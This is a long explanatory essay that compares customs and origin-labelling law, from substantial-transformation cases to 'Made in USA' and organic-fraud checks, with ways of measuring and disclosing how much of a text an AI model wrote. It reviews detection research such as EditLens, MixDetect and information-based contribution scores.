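The wording goes back to a dispute over corks. Anheuser-Busch imported corks from Spain, paid duty on them and used them in bottles of beer for export. The law refunded the duty on imported materials if a company used them to manufacture something in the United States and then exported it. The brewery claimed $27,000, arguing that it had manufactured new corks out of the Spanish ones.

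Anheuser-Busch's workers in St. Louis sorted the corks, discarded the bad ones and branded the rest. They blew out the dust and worms, washed and steamed the corks, dried them and sealed their pores in a bath of glycerin and alcohol. The process took up to three days, and without it the beer would have gone flat or tasted of cork. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the company's claim in *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Association v. United States* (1908), because a "new and different article must emerge" and a treated cork "is still a cork". Under this test, work can be skilled, slow and necessary without transforming the product. A copy-editor may likewise make an unpublishable manuscript publishable without becoming its author.

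Later judges have had to apply the test to assembly, which is harder. *Uniroyal, Inc. v. United States* (U.S. Court of International Trade, 1982) concerned leather shoe uppers from Indonesia that were complete except for the outsoles. An American company, Stride-Rite, stitched on the outsoles and sold the shoes. If that work had transformed the uppers, the shoes would not have had to be marked as Indonesian.

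The judge compared the work in the two countries. Twelve pairs of uppers took about four hours to make, while attaching their soles took half an hour. Labour on the uppers cost about eight times as much and involved at least five highly skilled operations, compared with one for attaching the soles. The judge called the upper "the very essence of the completed shoe" and likened Stride-Rite's work to sewing buttons on a shirt. The American leather in the uppers didn't change the outcome, because the Indonesian factory had already turned it into something close to a shoe.

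The judge's comparison of hours and wages would work badly for text. If a model drafts a story in 20 seconds and a person then spends 20 minutes on the last paragraph, the person has worked 60 times as long, so measured by time the story is almost entirely the person's. The question of essence suits text better, because a reader can ask whether the plot, the argument or the reporting was already in place before the second contributor started.

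In *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Court of International Trade considered whether a military flashlight assembled in Vermont counted as American for government purchasing. The flashlight had about 50 components, nearly all of them Chinese, and workers assembled, tested and boxed each flashlight in about seven minutes. Energizer argued that it was American, citing the number of parts and the training of its staff. But nineteen of the components were screws, washers or nuts, and in a demonstration video, staff who were not fully trained took only about six minutes longer.

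The judge ruled that the flashlight was Chinese because its parts had not changed in name, character or use. A lens was still called a lens inside the finished flashlight, and no part changed its shape or material. Every part also had a "pre-determined end-use" in this flashlight when it arrived, including wires that the Chinese supplier had already cut to length.

Someone does something similar when they ask a model for five sections of a report, each written for its place in the outline, and then join them with a few linking sentences. The US Copyright Office is more generous about this kind of work, as its registration of Elisa Shupe's novel shows.

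### Why the results are hard to predict

Judges decide each case on its own facts, and the results are hard to reconcile. Kenner compares six decisions in *A Brief Overview of Several Decisions Discussing Substantial Transformation*. Peterson's *Substantial Transformation* adds others, including the photo album case below.

| Product | Work in the later country | Transformed? |
|---|---|---|
| Toothbrushes (1940) | Drilling imported handles, inserting and trimming bristles | Yes |
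| Shoes (1982) | Attaching soles to finished uppers | No |
| Pillowcases (1984) | Cutting and sewing cloth that already had cutting lines marked on it | Yes |
| Hand tools (1992) | Heat-treating, plating and assembling finished parts | No |
| Photo albums (1992) | Putting filler sheets into a binder | Yes |
| Flashlights (2016) | Assembling about 50 parts | No |

It is hard to see why filling a binder transforms its contents when building a flashlight doesn't transform its parts. Kenner, who represented the government in the flashlight case, suspects that judges now expect more complex work than they did in 1940. Kenner also wonders whether the judges in the toothbrush case would have decided the hand tool and flashlight cases differently.

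Judges don't always compare the same things. In the flashlight case, the judge compared each component before and after assembly, and by that test a screw remains a screw. A judge who compared all the parts together with the finished flashlight would see a new product with a new use. Peterson, a lawyer for importers, considers the component-by-component method a mistake. The choice of method would matter just as much for text. Suppose a model writes ten paragraphs in favour of a new bypass, and a person reorders them, cuts two and adds a conclusion against it. Most of the sentences are unchanged, but the article now argues the opposite.

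The idea of a pre-determined use causes similar problems. The pillowcase cloth arrived with its cutting lines stencilled on, so its use was settled too. In 2022 a judge in a dispute over backup power supplies pointed out that, applied strictly, the idea would mean no assembly could ever count, because factories buy parts for a purpose. "That is not, and cannot be, the law," the judge wrote in a passage quoted by Peterson, who represented the importer in that case.

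Judges also disagree about the essence test. The flashlight judge treated it as a side issue at best. In the final decision on the power supplies, *Cyber Power Systems (USA) Inc. v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Court of International Trade refused to let the origin of one critical component, the main circuit board, determine the origin of the whole product. A few months later, US customs decided that an actuator assembled in Mexico around a Chinese motor was still Chinese. According to Trade Law Daily (2023), the agency maintained that the court had not overruled the tests of essence and pre-determined use, but had only cautioned that they were among many factors.

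They even disagree about whether the value added by the work matters. Some use it as a cross-check, but the judge in the hand-tool case rejected it because two importers who did identical work could get different labels by charging different prices.

Cyber Power won on only one of its six models. Its records showed that workers in the Philippines had built that model's main circuit board from 128 types of component before assembling the rest, and the judge found that this made a new product. For the other five, the company had manuals, diagrams and flowcharts, but nothing that tied them to the goods in the shipment. Because the importer had to prove what happened in the factory, the judge did not decide whether the work on those models had transformed the parts.

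### Three ways to avoid the judgement

Governments have tried to write rules that depend less on a judge's impression. Peterson describes three alternatives to the substantial transformation test: a change of tariff code, a minimum share of local value, and a list of processes that establish origin. In 1995 the World Customs Organization, which coordinates customs practice, started a three-year project to agree on one set of worldwide rules. Delegates met for about eight years but could not agree even on the basic principles, mostly because each country preferred the system it already had.

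A tariff-shift rule uses the international catalogue that gives every traded product a code. A product originates in the country where processing moved its foreign materials from one code to another. Milling wheat into flour changes the code, and so does baking the flour into bread. The rule usually gives a predictable result, but the catalogue was designed to sort goods for taxation, not to measure how much work it takes to turn one into another. One code covers thousands of silicone products and their raw materials, so a factory can turn those materials into a product without changing the code.

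A tariff-shift rule for text would need its own catalogue, with codes for categories such as notes, articles, summaries and translations. A model that turned notes into an article would change the code, while one that corrected commas would not. But the person who reversed the argument about the bypass would get no credit, because the text was an article before and after.

Value rules use a minimum percentage instead, like the one for the chair from Oman. The US trade agreement with Bahrain has the same minimum, with this formula:

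(local materials + direct local processing) ÷ appraised value of the product ≥ 35%

"Local" covers both countries. Suppose a factory in Bahrain sells a roll of plastic film worth $100. It spends $5 on Bahraini materials, $22 on direct processing and $30 on plastic chips from outside both countries. The remaining $43 is overheads and profit. The local share is (5 + 22) ÷ 100, or 27%, so the film fails.

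It could still pass if the $30 of chips counted as local, which would require the factory to transform them twice, first into an intermediate product and then into the film. The share would then be (5 + 22 + 30) ÷ 100, or 57%. The U.S. Court of International Trade confirmed this in August 2026 in *JBF Bahrain W.L.L. v. United States*. The importer, which also made plastic film, wanted to use a tariff-shift test, as the two governments had agreed in a side letter. The judge held that the statute requires substantial transformation and overrides the customs regulation based on that letter. The film would apparently have failed the tariff-shift test anyway, since customs had found that the intermediate product and the finished film had the same tariff code.

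A percentage rule can therefore depend on a transformation test, because somebody has to decide which materials have become local. The result also depends on whether the calculation adds up local content or subtracts foreign content. Other agreements, such as the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, allow some importers to subtract the value of foreign materials from the full price. For the same roll of film, that gives (100 − 30) ÷ 100, or 70%, because the overheads and profit now count as local.

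A rule for text would require the same choice. In the version of Text C with 400 quoted words, the writer composed 550 words and the model 50. The human share is 55% if it is calculated by adding up the writer's own words, and 95% if it is calculated by subtracting the model's words from the total. The text would qualify for a badge that requires 90% human content only under the second method.

The flashlight shows that a large share of a product's value can come from a country that did little to transform it. Energizer put its American production costs at 45% of the $23.55 total. That is well above 35%, although the Bahrain formula counts only direct processing and might give a lower figure. The judge gave the percentage little weight because those costs covered about seven minutes of work.

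The remaining option is to list the processes that confer origin, such as refining petroleum or galvanizing steel. American rules for clothing depend largely on where workers sew the main seams. Lists are the most predictable of these rules as long as everyone agrees on what belongs in them, but they can produce odd results. In Peterson's example, a $200 down comforter starts as $5 of fabric from country A. Workers in country B sew the fabric into a shell, and workers in country C fill and close it. The comforter counts as a product of country A because the origin of most textiles other than clothing depends on where the fabric was formed.

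### Work that never counts

Many origin rules also list operations that are too minor to change a product's origin. The Bahrain agreement excludes simple combining, packaging, and dilution with water or anything else that doesn't materially alter the product. The EU's customs rules have a longer list, including washing, sorting, cutting up, repacking, labelling and simple assembly. The lists in the EU's trade agreements typically add simple mixing.

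The exemption for standard editing in the EU's AI Act works in much the same way. Correcting a text's spelling doesn't change who wrote it, for the same reason that washing a Spanish cork doesn't change where it was made, and nobody has to calculate a share in either case. But the two rules differ in three ways that a drafter of text rules could learn from.

Customs lists name specific operations, whereas the AI guidelines depend mainly on how much an edit changes the text. Naming operations works better for factories, where washing is much the same each time, than for text, where "rewrite this paragraph" may change two words or all of them.

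Under the EU's customs list, combining minor operations such as washing, sorting, repacking and labeling does not give a product a new origin. The AI guidelines are less clear about how small edits add up. If a writer asks a model to fix the grammar, then smooth the phrasing, then shorten the long sentences, each request may look like standard editing, even though the final text reads quite differently from the original. Because whether editing counts as standard depends on its effect, it would make more sense to compare the final text with the original than to judge each request separately.

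EU trade agreements often define a "simple" operation as one that needs no special skills or equipment. That definition would be useless for text because a model can write a sonnet as readily as it fixes a comma. How hard a task is for a person doesn't show how much of the text the model changed.

The lists could also apply to people who do minor work on machine-written text. Correcting the punctuation in a model's article, or diluting it with quotations, would not make it human-written. Careful inspection would not be enough either, since Anheuser-Busch inspected every cork and the corks still did not count as made in the United States.

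### Why the order of work matters

Under the EU's customs code, a product made in more than one country is treated as coming from the country where it was last substantially processed. The processing must be economically justified, take place in a business equipped for it, and either result in a new product or represent "an important stage of manufacture". This wording seems somewhat broader than the American test, which requires a new article, because an important stage can be enough on its own.

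Both systems treat the whole product as made in the last country that did enough work on it. The label can therefore change if each country does the same work as before but the order is reversed.

Applied to text, such a rule would treat these two cases differently:

- **A person rewrites a model's draft.** If the rewriting is substantial, the text becomes human, and the model's draft is only a raw material.
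- **A model rewrites a person's draft.** If the rewriting is substantial, the text becomes machine-written, even if the person spent months on the original.

Amazon's rule for ebooks is nearly the reverse of a last-transformation rule, because it goes by the first draft. A last-transformation rule gives a writer who starts from a bad machine draft a reason to rework it substantially. It would also require disclosure from a novelist who has a model rewrite every page of a finished manuscript, though Amazon might accept such changes as improvements to the novelist's own text.

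But it leaves out whatever came before. A buyer of the Indonesian shoes would not learn that the leather was American. Likewise, the rewritten draft's readers would not be told that a model chose its structure, even though the model's plan and arguments may remain intact after a substantial change of wording.

The steps in producing a text are also harder to put in order than the steps in making a shoe. A shoe usually passes from one factory to the next only once, but a writer may draft a paragraph, have a model rewrite it, restore half of the original and then ask for a new ending. The last substantial change may come from the writer in one section and from the model in the next. A last-transformation rule would therefore require either a history of the document or separate treatment of each section. It would also encourage token rewrites at the end, which is presumably one reason the EU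 requires the last step to be substantial and economically justified.

### "Made in USA" and other claims

The standard for advertising a product as American is much stricter than the one for deciding which country's name it must carry. The claim is optional, as the National Law Review notes, but a company that prints "Made in USA" must be able to justify it.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Made in USA Labeling* (2021) sets three conditions for an unqualified claim. Final assembly or processing must take place in the United States, all significant processing must take place there, and "all or virtually all" of the ingredients or components must be made and sourced there. The text in force in July 2026 gives no percentage for "virtually all".

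The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, separates unqualified claims from qualified ones, which include a limitation or explanation. Examples from NIST, the US standards agency, show why a percentage alone would not be enough. A clock radio made in the United States from American parts can probably still be labeled "Made in USA" if its plastic case began as imported petroleum, because the petroleum is an insignificant part of the radio and far removed from the finished product. But in a device for cleaning cloth diapers, the only imported part was a clip. The clip may have cost little, but the device didn't work without it, so the company changed its label to "Made in USA from US and Imported Parts".

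The clip is a good analogy for the 50 machine-written words in Text C. The petroleum is more like a model's early suggestion of a topic, which is only distantly related to the final text after several rounds of a person's own research and writing.

Assembly alone is not enough either. On 17 November 2026, the FTC filed a case against Elk River, an Alabama company that advertised its safety harnesses as made in the USA. The company did the final assembly in Alabama, but the agency alleges that most components and materials came from abroad, including parts essential to the harnesses' operation (Nordqvist, 2026, *FTC harness case shows what companies need to substantiate a Made in USA label*). The FTC had warned companies about such labels in July (Appel, 2026, *FTC warns companies about 'Made in USA' labels*).

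California does set a percentage. Since 2016, its law has allowed an unqualified claim if foreign parts make up no more than 5% of the product's final wholesale value. The limit rises to 10% if the manufacturer can neither make the foreign parts in the United States nor buy them there at any price. A lamp with a wholesale value of $80 could therefore contain $4 of foreign parts, or $8 if the parts were unavailable domestically. The extra allowance resembles the one for minor non-organic ingredients in organic food. A lamp with a cheap but essential foreign clip might meet California's limit and still fail the federal standard, so a company that sells nationally can't rely on the percentage.

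Meat has its own rule. Packers used to be able to label imported meat "Product of USA" even if they had only cut it up or repackaged it in the United States, work that customs lists often treat as too minor to matter. Since 1 January 2026, the US Department of Agriculture has allowed the unqualified claim only on meat from animals born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the country. Beef from a calf born in Mexico but raised and slaughtered in Texas doesn't qualify. Packers can still state which steps took place in the United States, such as slicing and packaging imported pork.

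Because the standards for voluntary claims are strict, a product may need no foreign-origin label and still not qualify for a plain "Made in USA" label. In the toothbrush case of 1940, the imported handles made up 30% of the value, and the court still treated the finished brushes as products of the United States. A company that made the same brushes today might not have to name a foreign country, but it could hardly call them "Made in USA" without qualification. It could instead print "Made in USA with imported handles".

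Rules for text could leave the same gap. The threshold for a compulsory "AI-generated" label can differ from the one for a voluntary "human-written" label, so an article that a reporter thoroughly rewrote from a machine draft might qualify for neither. Its publisher could say nothing, or could use a short qualified claim such as "Written by our reporter from an AI-generated draft". Readers would then know the order of work, which neither of the simpler labels shows.

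## Can the machine's share of a text be measured?

Disclosure rules based on a percentage require measuring the machine's share of a text, while a label such as "Written by our reporter from an AI-generated draft" does not. If the writer kept the drafts and the chat log, anyone can compare the versions and count the changes. If only the finished text survives, software has to estimate how much of it a model wrote or changed. Counting is more reliable than estimating, but it still requires someone to decide what to count.

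### Counting with the drafts in hand

The simplest measure is the model's share of the words in the final text. It is 30% for Text A (the polished article), 60% for Text B (the machine draft that a person partly rewrote) and 5% for Text C (the opinion piece with 50 machine-written words). This measure suits Text C, where each passage has one author, better than it suits Text A. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, both contribute to every sentence. Even if the model replaces each word with a synonym, the ideas are still the person's, so it would be misleading to call the paragraph 100% machine-written.

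*Edit distance* measures change instead. It is the fewest words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into another. Shan and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer version to get a share. Text A has 300 replacements in 1,000 words, or 30%. Text C has 50 insertions, or 5%.

For Text B, the edit distance depends on which version it is measured from. The person's notes have 150 words and the article has 1,000, so the distance between them is at least 85%, and it reaches 100% if none of the notes' wording survives. But that figure includes the 400 words the person rewrote. The distance from the model's draft to the final article is 40%, all of it the person's work. Edit distance measures how much a text changed but not who changed it, so a rule would have to specify which versions to compare.

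Edit distance also exaggerates some changes. If a model moves a 100-word paragraph from the end of an article to the beginning, that counts as 100 deletions and 100 insertions, or 20% of a 1,000-word text, although the wording is the same. Measures based on file compression can treat the moved paragraph as a copy. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, cites research in which such a measure correlated at 0.81 with editing time, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for edit distance.

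A rule could also count sentences. Suppose each sample text has 40 sentences of 25 words. If the model spread its 300 changes through Text A, it may have altered all 40 sentences. If the person rewrote 16 whole sentences of Text B, the other 24 are still the model's. The model wrote two of the sentences in Text C.

| Measure | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the final text that came from the model | 30% | 60% | 5% |
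| Edit distance from the person's own text | 30% | 85% to 100% | 5% |
| Sentences that contain the model's words | 100% | 60% | 5% |

Text B has the largest machine share by words, but Text A has the largest by sentences. A rule that required a label when the machine's share of sentences exceeded 70% would apply to the polished article but not to the machine draft. The sentence figures also depend on where the changes fall. If the model had made its 300 changes by completely rewriting 12 sentences, the figure for Text A would drop to 30%. If the person had changed ten words in every sentence of Text B, its figure would rise to 100%.

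Giving a model a limit doesn't reliably control how much of a text it changes. Shan and colleagues asked models to change 30%, 50% or 70% of a text, but treated those numbers only as targets and measured the actual change in every result. A newspaper that let models change up to 30% of an article would also have to measure the change in each article.

### Measuring information instead of words

Xie and colleagues measure how much of the information in a text came from the person, rather than counting words. They reason that if a person's input makes the model's output easy to predict, the person supplied most of the information in it. They first posted the measure in 2024 and presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics.

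Because language models work by predicting words, they can also calculate how likely a whole text is. The less likely the text, the higher its *surprisal* (the negative logarithm of its probability). Xie and colleagues calculate the surprisal of the output with and without the person's input:

human contribution = (surprisal without the input − surprisal with the input) ÷ surprisal without the input

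Suppose an article about a flood has a surprisal of 500 without any input and 100 once the model has the reporter's detailed notes. The human contribution is (500 − 100) ÷ 500, or 80%. If the reporter had typed only "write about the flood", the surprisal might fall only to 450, and the human contribution would be 10%.

To test the formula, the researchers collected 2,000 each of news articles, poems, scientific paper abstracts and patent abstracts. Models polished the complete texts or wrote new ones from a summary, a title or just a subject. They did not write poems from a subject alone. For every type of text, the scores were generally highest for polished texts, followed by those written from summaries, titles and subjects.

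Three people then judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs had the larger human contribution. The scores matched their judgements in 95.93% of pairs. However, the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most mismatches had a gap below 0.2. The test therefore left out the closest cases, which matter most near a threshold.

The researchers also scored real ChatGPT conversations. One user pasted in the opening of a story and asked ChatGPT to rewrite it in the second person, and the result scored 92.86% human. Another asked for a 50-word description of an animal that was half elephant and half mouse, and the result scored 16.14% human, although the idea for the animal was entirely the user's.

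Text A would probably get a high human score, because the model had the person's whole article before it changed anything. That seems fairer than counting the 300 replaced words against the writer. Text B would probably score lower, since 150 words of notes leave the model a lot to fill in. The basic formula also leaves out the 400 words the person rewrote afterwards, because it covers only what the person gave the model.

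Some of the results depend on the settings used to generate the text. In the earlier version of the paper, Xie and colleagues found that the human share fell when they asked for a longer text from the same title, and when they raised the model's "temperature", which makes its choice of words more random. Two writers could type the same prompt and end up on opposite sides of a threshold because their software used different temperatures.

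A more basic problem is that information isn't the same as contribution. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) added a few meaningless codes to a prompt that otherwise gave only a title, and had the model copy them into its article. The resulting articles scored as more human than articles based on a person's key ideas. The codes are almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so the formula counts them as a large human contribution. With one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15% when it had the prompt without the codes.

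Xie and colleagues warned that their measure covers information, not creativity or authorship. They also found that instructing models to use rare words or imitate human writing barely affected the scores. Ignoring codes would not be enough, because names, quotations and technical terms can raise the score in the same way, and those are often real contributions.

Amin and colleagues also identify a limit on every method that uses only a prompt and its output. Neither shows who wrote the prompt, which the user may have pasted from another model. Suppose a detailed prompt would make the human contribution 80% if the user wrote it and 0% if a model did. The prompt and output are the same in both cases, so any method must give both the same figure, which will be wrong by at least 40 points in one of them. This is a worst case, and the researchers accept that such estimates can be accurate on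 average. That may be good enough for studying how people use chatbots, but not for deciding whether a particular writer broke a rule.

### Estimating the editing from the text alone

Outsiders rarely have a text's drafts, but a detector called EditLens estimates from the finished text how much AI editing it has had. Three of its four authors work at Pangram, whose detector Substack uses.

Thai and colleagues started with reviews, stories, news and educational articles that people had written before modern chatbots existed. They had three commercial models edit these texts, using 303 instructions such as "Make this more descriptive", and also write new texts from scratch. They measured how much each edited version differed from its original. One of their two measures turns both versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates the distance between the lists. They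 then trained a model called EditLens on 60,000 examples to predict the difference from the edited version alone.

The researchers treated distances up to 0.03 as fully human, after inspecting edits by hand and judging which were too small to matter. They treated distances of 0.15 or more as fully AI-generated, because that point best separated the heaviest edits from texts that models had written from scratch. A distance of 0.09 is halfway between the two thresholds, but this doesn't mean that a model wrote half the words. A person's article can count as fully AI-generated if a model rewrites it thoroughly enough.

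To test the distances against human judgment, three experienced readers were given 100 pairs of edited texts and asked which text in each pair had more AI editing. Agreement among the readers and the distance measure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The distances are a reasonable but inexact guide to how much editing people see.

The best versions of EditLens separated purely human texts from all others with 94.0% accuracy, and correctly sorted 90.2% of texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was lower for kinds of text that were not in the training data. It fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on emails, and to 0.850 on texts from a model that the researchers had left out.

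In a separate test, the researchers applied nine preset edits from the writing assistant Grammarly to 197 human-written texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. This order fits the European Commission's guidelines, which exempt corrections, but not summaries, from marking. But a summary should add no new ideas, so a high score can reflect a large change in wording and length rather than a large intellectual contribution.

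Shan and colleagues tested EditLens independently. A smaller version caught 91% of edited texts at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, but it was weaker at separating edited texts from generated ones. When they sorted texts into three classes, edited texts were misclassified as human far more often than as generated. Edited writing is therefore not simply a midpoint between human and machine writing, although a scale from 0 to 1 suggests it is.

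### Scoring each word

An overall score doesn't show whether a model changed a little everywhere or a lot in one place. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by estimating how likely it is that AI edited each word and how large the change was. Its overall score is the share of edited words multiplied by the average size of the changes.

The researchers trained it on the EditLens texts by matching each edited version with its original, word by word. An unchanged word gets 0 and an inserted word gets 1. A replacement gets a value between 0 and 1, depending on how much its meaning in context differs from the original word's.

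This method can give two very different texts almost the same score. If the 300 replacements in Text A are close synonyms with an average value of 0.2, its score is 30% × 0.2, or 6%. The 50 inserted words in Text C have a value of 1, so its score is 5% × 1, or 5%. But the values for individual words would ideally show small changes throughout Text A and one solid block in Text C. An editor could then check that block, or label it separately, as the EU's Code of Practice allows.

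MixDetect is better at finding edited words than at judging how much they changed. Given a random edited word and a random unedited one, it scores the edited word higher 88.5% of the time. For replaced words, though, the correlation between the estimated and actual size of the change is only 0.384. In sorting whole texts into three classes, it had an F1 score of 0.916, compared with 0.881 for a small public version of EditLens.

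When people revised 86 human drafts, the average score stayed at about 0.011, whereas model-edited versions averaged 0.594, so the score doesn't simply react to revision. The results were less consistent when people edited machine-written text, which should lower the score. It fell in 96.8% of cases in one dataset but only 66.5% in another. In the first dataset, it also fell in passages that nobody had changed, by about a third as much as in the edited ones. A word's score therefore depends partly on the surrounding text, and a writer who reworks one paragraph may lower the estimated machine share of the next.

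MixDetect and EditLens rank texts in nearly the same order, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both were trained on the same examples. Bao and colleagues say that nobody should use MixDetect as the sole basis for a high-stakes decision about a person.

Neither system identifies who wrote the original. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues propose a detector called RACE that sorts texts into four classes by who created them and who edited them. In this scheme, Text A is a human text that a model edited, and Text B is a machine text that a person edited. This distinction would help with a rule like Amazon's, which depends on who wrote the first draft.

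### Why the middle of the scale is a bad place for a cut-off

In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detection gets steadily easier as a model does more of the work. To build OpAI-Bench, a collection released in June, they had models edit 15,722 student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts step by step, with each version building on the one before.

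| Version | Sentences edited so far | What the model did at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Nothing |
| 1 | 15% | Polished |
| 2 | 25% | Paraphrased |
| 3 | 40% | Changed the style |
| 4 | 50% | Shortened |
| 5 | 60% | Expanded |
| 6 | 75% | Changed the style |
| 7 | 90% | Paraphrased |
| 8 | 100% | Polished |

Detectors often had more trouble with mixed versions than with either the human originals or the heavily edited texts. For example, the model Claude Haiku tried to identify the AI-edited sentences in student essays. Its F1 score (out of 100) was 65.5 when a model had edited 40% of the sentences, 52.7 at 50%, and 81.5 at 75%.

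The even mixture is only part of the explanation, because only the 50% version had sentences shortened by the model. When Bsharat and colleagues compared different edits at the same percentage, shortening was generally harder to detect than paraphrasing or expanding, and detection performance did not always drop sharply at 50%. A smaller drop remained when they edited each version directly from the original instead of building on earlier edits.

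Not every detector did worst on partly edited text. Fast-DetectGPT, an older detector designed for fully generated text, caught 48.5% of the news articles with 15% of their sentences edited, but only 23.9% of those with every sentence edited.

OpAI-Bench did not include EditLens or MixDetect, which might do better because they were trained on edited text. In the EditLens study, the average score rose after each of five successive edits. Even so, EditLens had its lowest F1 score on edited texts, at 0.868, compared with 0.904 for human texts and 0.941 for generated ones.

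With a 50% cut-off, many of the disputed cases would therefore fall where detectors are often least reliable. Two articles with the same share of edited sentences could also get different results because a model shortened one and expanded the other. Cut-offs near either end of the scale are easier for detectors to apply. EditLens was 94.0% accurate at detecting whether AI had written or edited any of a text, and 96.4% accurate at separating fully generated texts from the rest. An inspector with complete drafts wouldn't find a 50% cut-off harder to apply, because counting 510 machine-written words is no harder than counting 10.

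A law with a numerical cut-off would also have to name the scoring software, because procedures can disagree even about whether a change makes texts look more or less machine-like. Kirichenko applied four procedures to Russian texts that the same models had written for the same tasks, with only the wording of the instructions changed. The new wording made the texts look less machine-like according to three procedures and more machine-like according to the fourth.

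### Rie Kudan's 5%

Even an accurate percentage can leave out most of what people want to know. In January 2024, after her novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* won Japan's Akutagawa Prize, Rie Kudan (sometimes spelled Qudan) said that about 5% of it came word for word from ChatGPT, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT Helped Write This Award-Winning Japanese Novel*. But she later explained that she had used the borrowed text only for the replies of a chatbot character called AI-built, and had modified it where appropriate, according to AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel*.

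That makes the 5% look fairly harmless, because the story presents the machine's words as a machine's. Shuichi Yoshida, a novelist on the prize jury, told reporters that the judges had hardly discussed AI. Yoshida said it may have seemed "just another character in the story", the South China Morning Post reported.

"This novel really started with chatGPT," Kudan told the broadcaster NHK, adding that she had made "full use" of it to conceive the story, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. The 5% does not include that help. Kudan also called the figure only an approximation in a later newspaper interview, preserved in News Sniffer's *Author Rie Qudan*.

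Interviewers kept asking Kudan exactly which parts made up the 5% written by AI. She says in the interview *Qudan Rie* that she never felt she had answered well or explained the distance she felt between herself and the AI. An advertising magazine then proposed the reverse, a story with 5% by Kudan and 95% by AI, and she thought comparing the two works might give people a clearer answer.

Readers of the novel would have learned more from a short note than from the percentage. The note could have said that ChatGPT supplied the chatbot's lines, which Kudan adapted, and that she also used it to develop the story. Readers could then have decided which of those facts mattered.

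### What no count captures

Ideas are the hardest contribution to measure. For the columnist who took the argument about the library's rent from a model but wrote every word, the machine share and the edit distance are both zero. The information-based formula doesn't help either, because it measures how much of a model's output comes from a person's input, and here the model influenced the person.

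Structure is nearly as difficult to measure. If a person writes an article from a model's outline, the machine share is again zero, although the outline may have determined which point comes first and what the article leaves out. Edit distance registers a change of order only when the model rearranges an existing draft, and even then it gives the same result whether the new order transforms the argument or just moves an anecdote.

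Counts also don't measure how much a sentence matters. The machine share of Text C would still be 5% if the model's 50 words described the library's carpet. The information-based measure weights words by how hard they are to predict, but this doesn't measure importance any better. As Amin and colleagues note, a decisive argument and an arbitrary code count equally if they are equally predictable.

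Even a one-word edit can introduce a serious error. Suppose a reporter writes that the council has not agreed to close the library, and a model drops the word "not" while tidying the sentence. In a 1,000-word article, the edit distance is 0.1%. MixDetect scores only the words that remain, so the missing word gets no score. Anyone who attended the council meeting would notice the mistake immediately, but an editor could not find it by looking at a percentage.

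## Who can check that a threshold has been met?

An inspector checking how much of an article a model wrote did not see it being written. Food and customs inspectors have the same problem, since organic corn looks like ordinary corn, and nobody can tell where a flashlight was assembled by looking at it. They rely mostly on records, and test the product only when a test can settle the question.

### Matching sales to harvests

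In the United States, a certifier inspects every organic farm and factory at least once a year. The inspection includes a *mass balance*, which compares what a business could have grown or bought with what it sold. Suppose a farm has 500 acres of organic corn, and corn in that area yields about 120 bushels an acre. The farm can sell about 60,000 bushels as organic. If its invoices add up to 100,000 bushels, the other 40,000 came from somewhere else.

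Randy Constant, a farmer and grain dealer from Missouri, got past these checks for years. He used his certified organic fields in Missouri and Nebraska as cover for selling ordinary grain at organic prices. Between 2010 and 2017 he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain for at least $142 million, and falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic. Most of it went into animal feed, so shoppers paid extra for "organic" meat and eggs from animals that had eaten ordinary grain. Prosecutors called it the largest organic fraud in American history. Constant pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in 2019 a federal judge sentenced him to ten years and two months in prison.

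Constant's buyers could see a valid certificate. But a certificate shows that a farm has organic fields, not that a particular truckload came from them.

Partly in response to grain frauds like this one, USDA tightened its rules, which businesses have had to follow since March 2024. Most brokers and traders used to be able to handle organic grain without certification, but now they need it. Every organic import needs an electronic certificate. Certifiers must make unannounced visits to at least 5% of their clients each year, and when they inspect a business they must do a mass balance and try to trace products back through the supply chain.

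A mass balance still can't catch everything. If drought cuts the 500-acre farm's harvest to 40,000 bushels, the farmer can buy 20,000 bushels of ordinary corn for cash and sell a believable 60,000. The certifier also depends on fees from the farms it inspects. The system works reasonably well because a cheat usually has to falsify records that other businesses also hold.

### Customs records and laboratory tests

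Customs officers open very few of the containers that enter a country. In the United States, the importer must take reasonable care to declare correctly where the goods come from, and must keep the supporting records for five years. Officers can audit those records long after the goods have been sold. Cyber Power, for instance, lost its case on most of its power supplies because it lacked such records.

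The maximum penalty rises with the importer's fault. It is generally twice the unpaid duty for negligence and four times the unpaid duty for gross negligence. For fraud, it is the full domestic value of the goods. An importer who avoided $25,000 in duty through negligence could owe a penalty of up to $50,000 as well as the duty.

Importers who are unsure which country counts as a product's origin can ask customs for an advance ruling. They describe the product and how it is made, and the ruling protects them only if the description is true. A similar procedure could work well for text, because a newspaper could ask about a routine instead of about each article. It might tell the regulator that its reporters write full drafts, a model rewrites them in a livelier style, and an editor compares the two versions. One answer would cover thousands of articles and settle for that newspaper whether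 a change of style goes beyond standard editing.

Requiring publishers to keep records, as importers must, would be harsher. Importers without records often lose automatically. If publishers without drafts did too, the rule would catch every writer who works in one file and saves over it.

Laboratories can help check physical thresholds. They can measure the share of modified DNA in maize flour and compare it with the EU's 0.9% threshold. They can also find pesticide residues in food sold as organic, though food without residues isn't necessarily organic. Often a test result is only a lead for investigators. When the EU sampled 320 consignments of imported honey in 2021 and 2022, its laboratories suspected that 46% contained added syrup, and anti-fraud officers then had to follow up with the companies.

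### How often detectors are wrong

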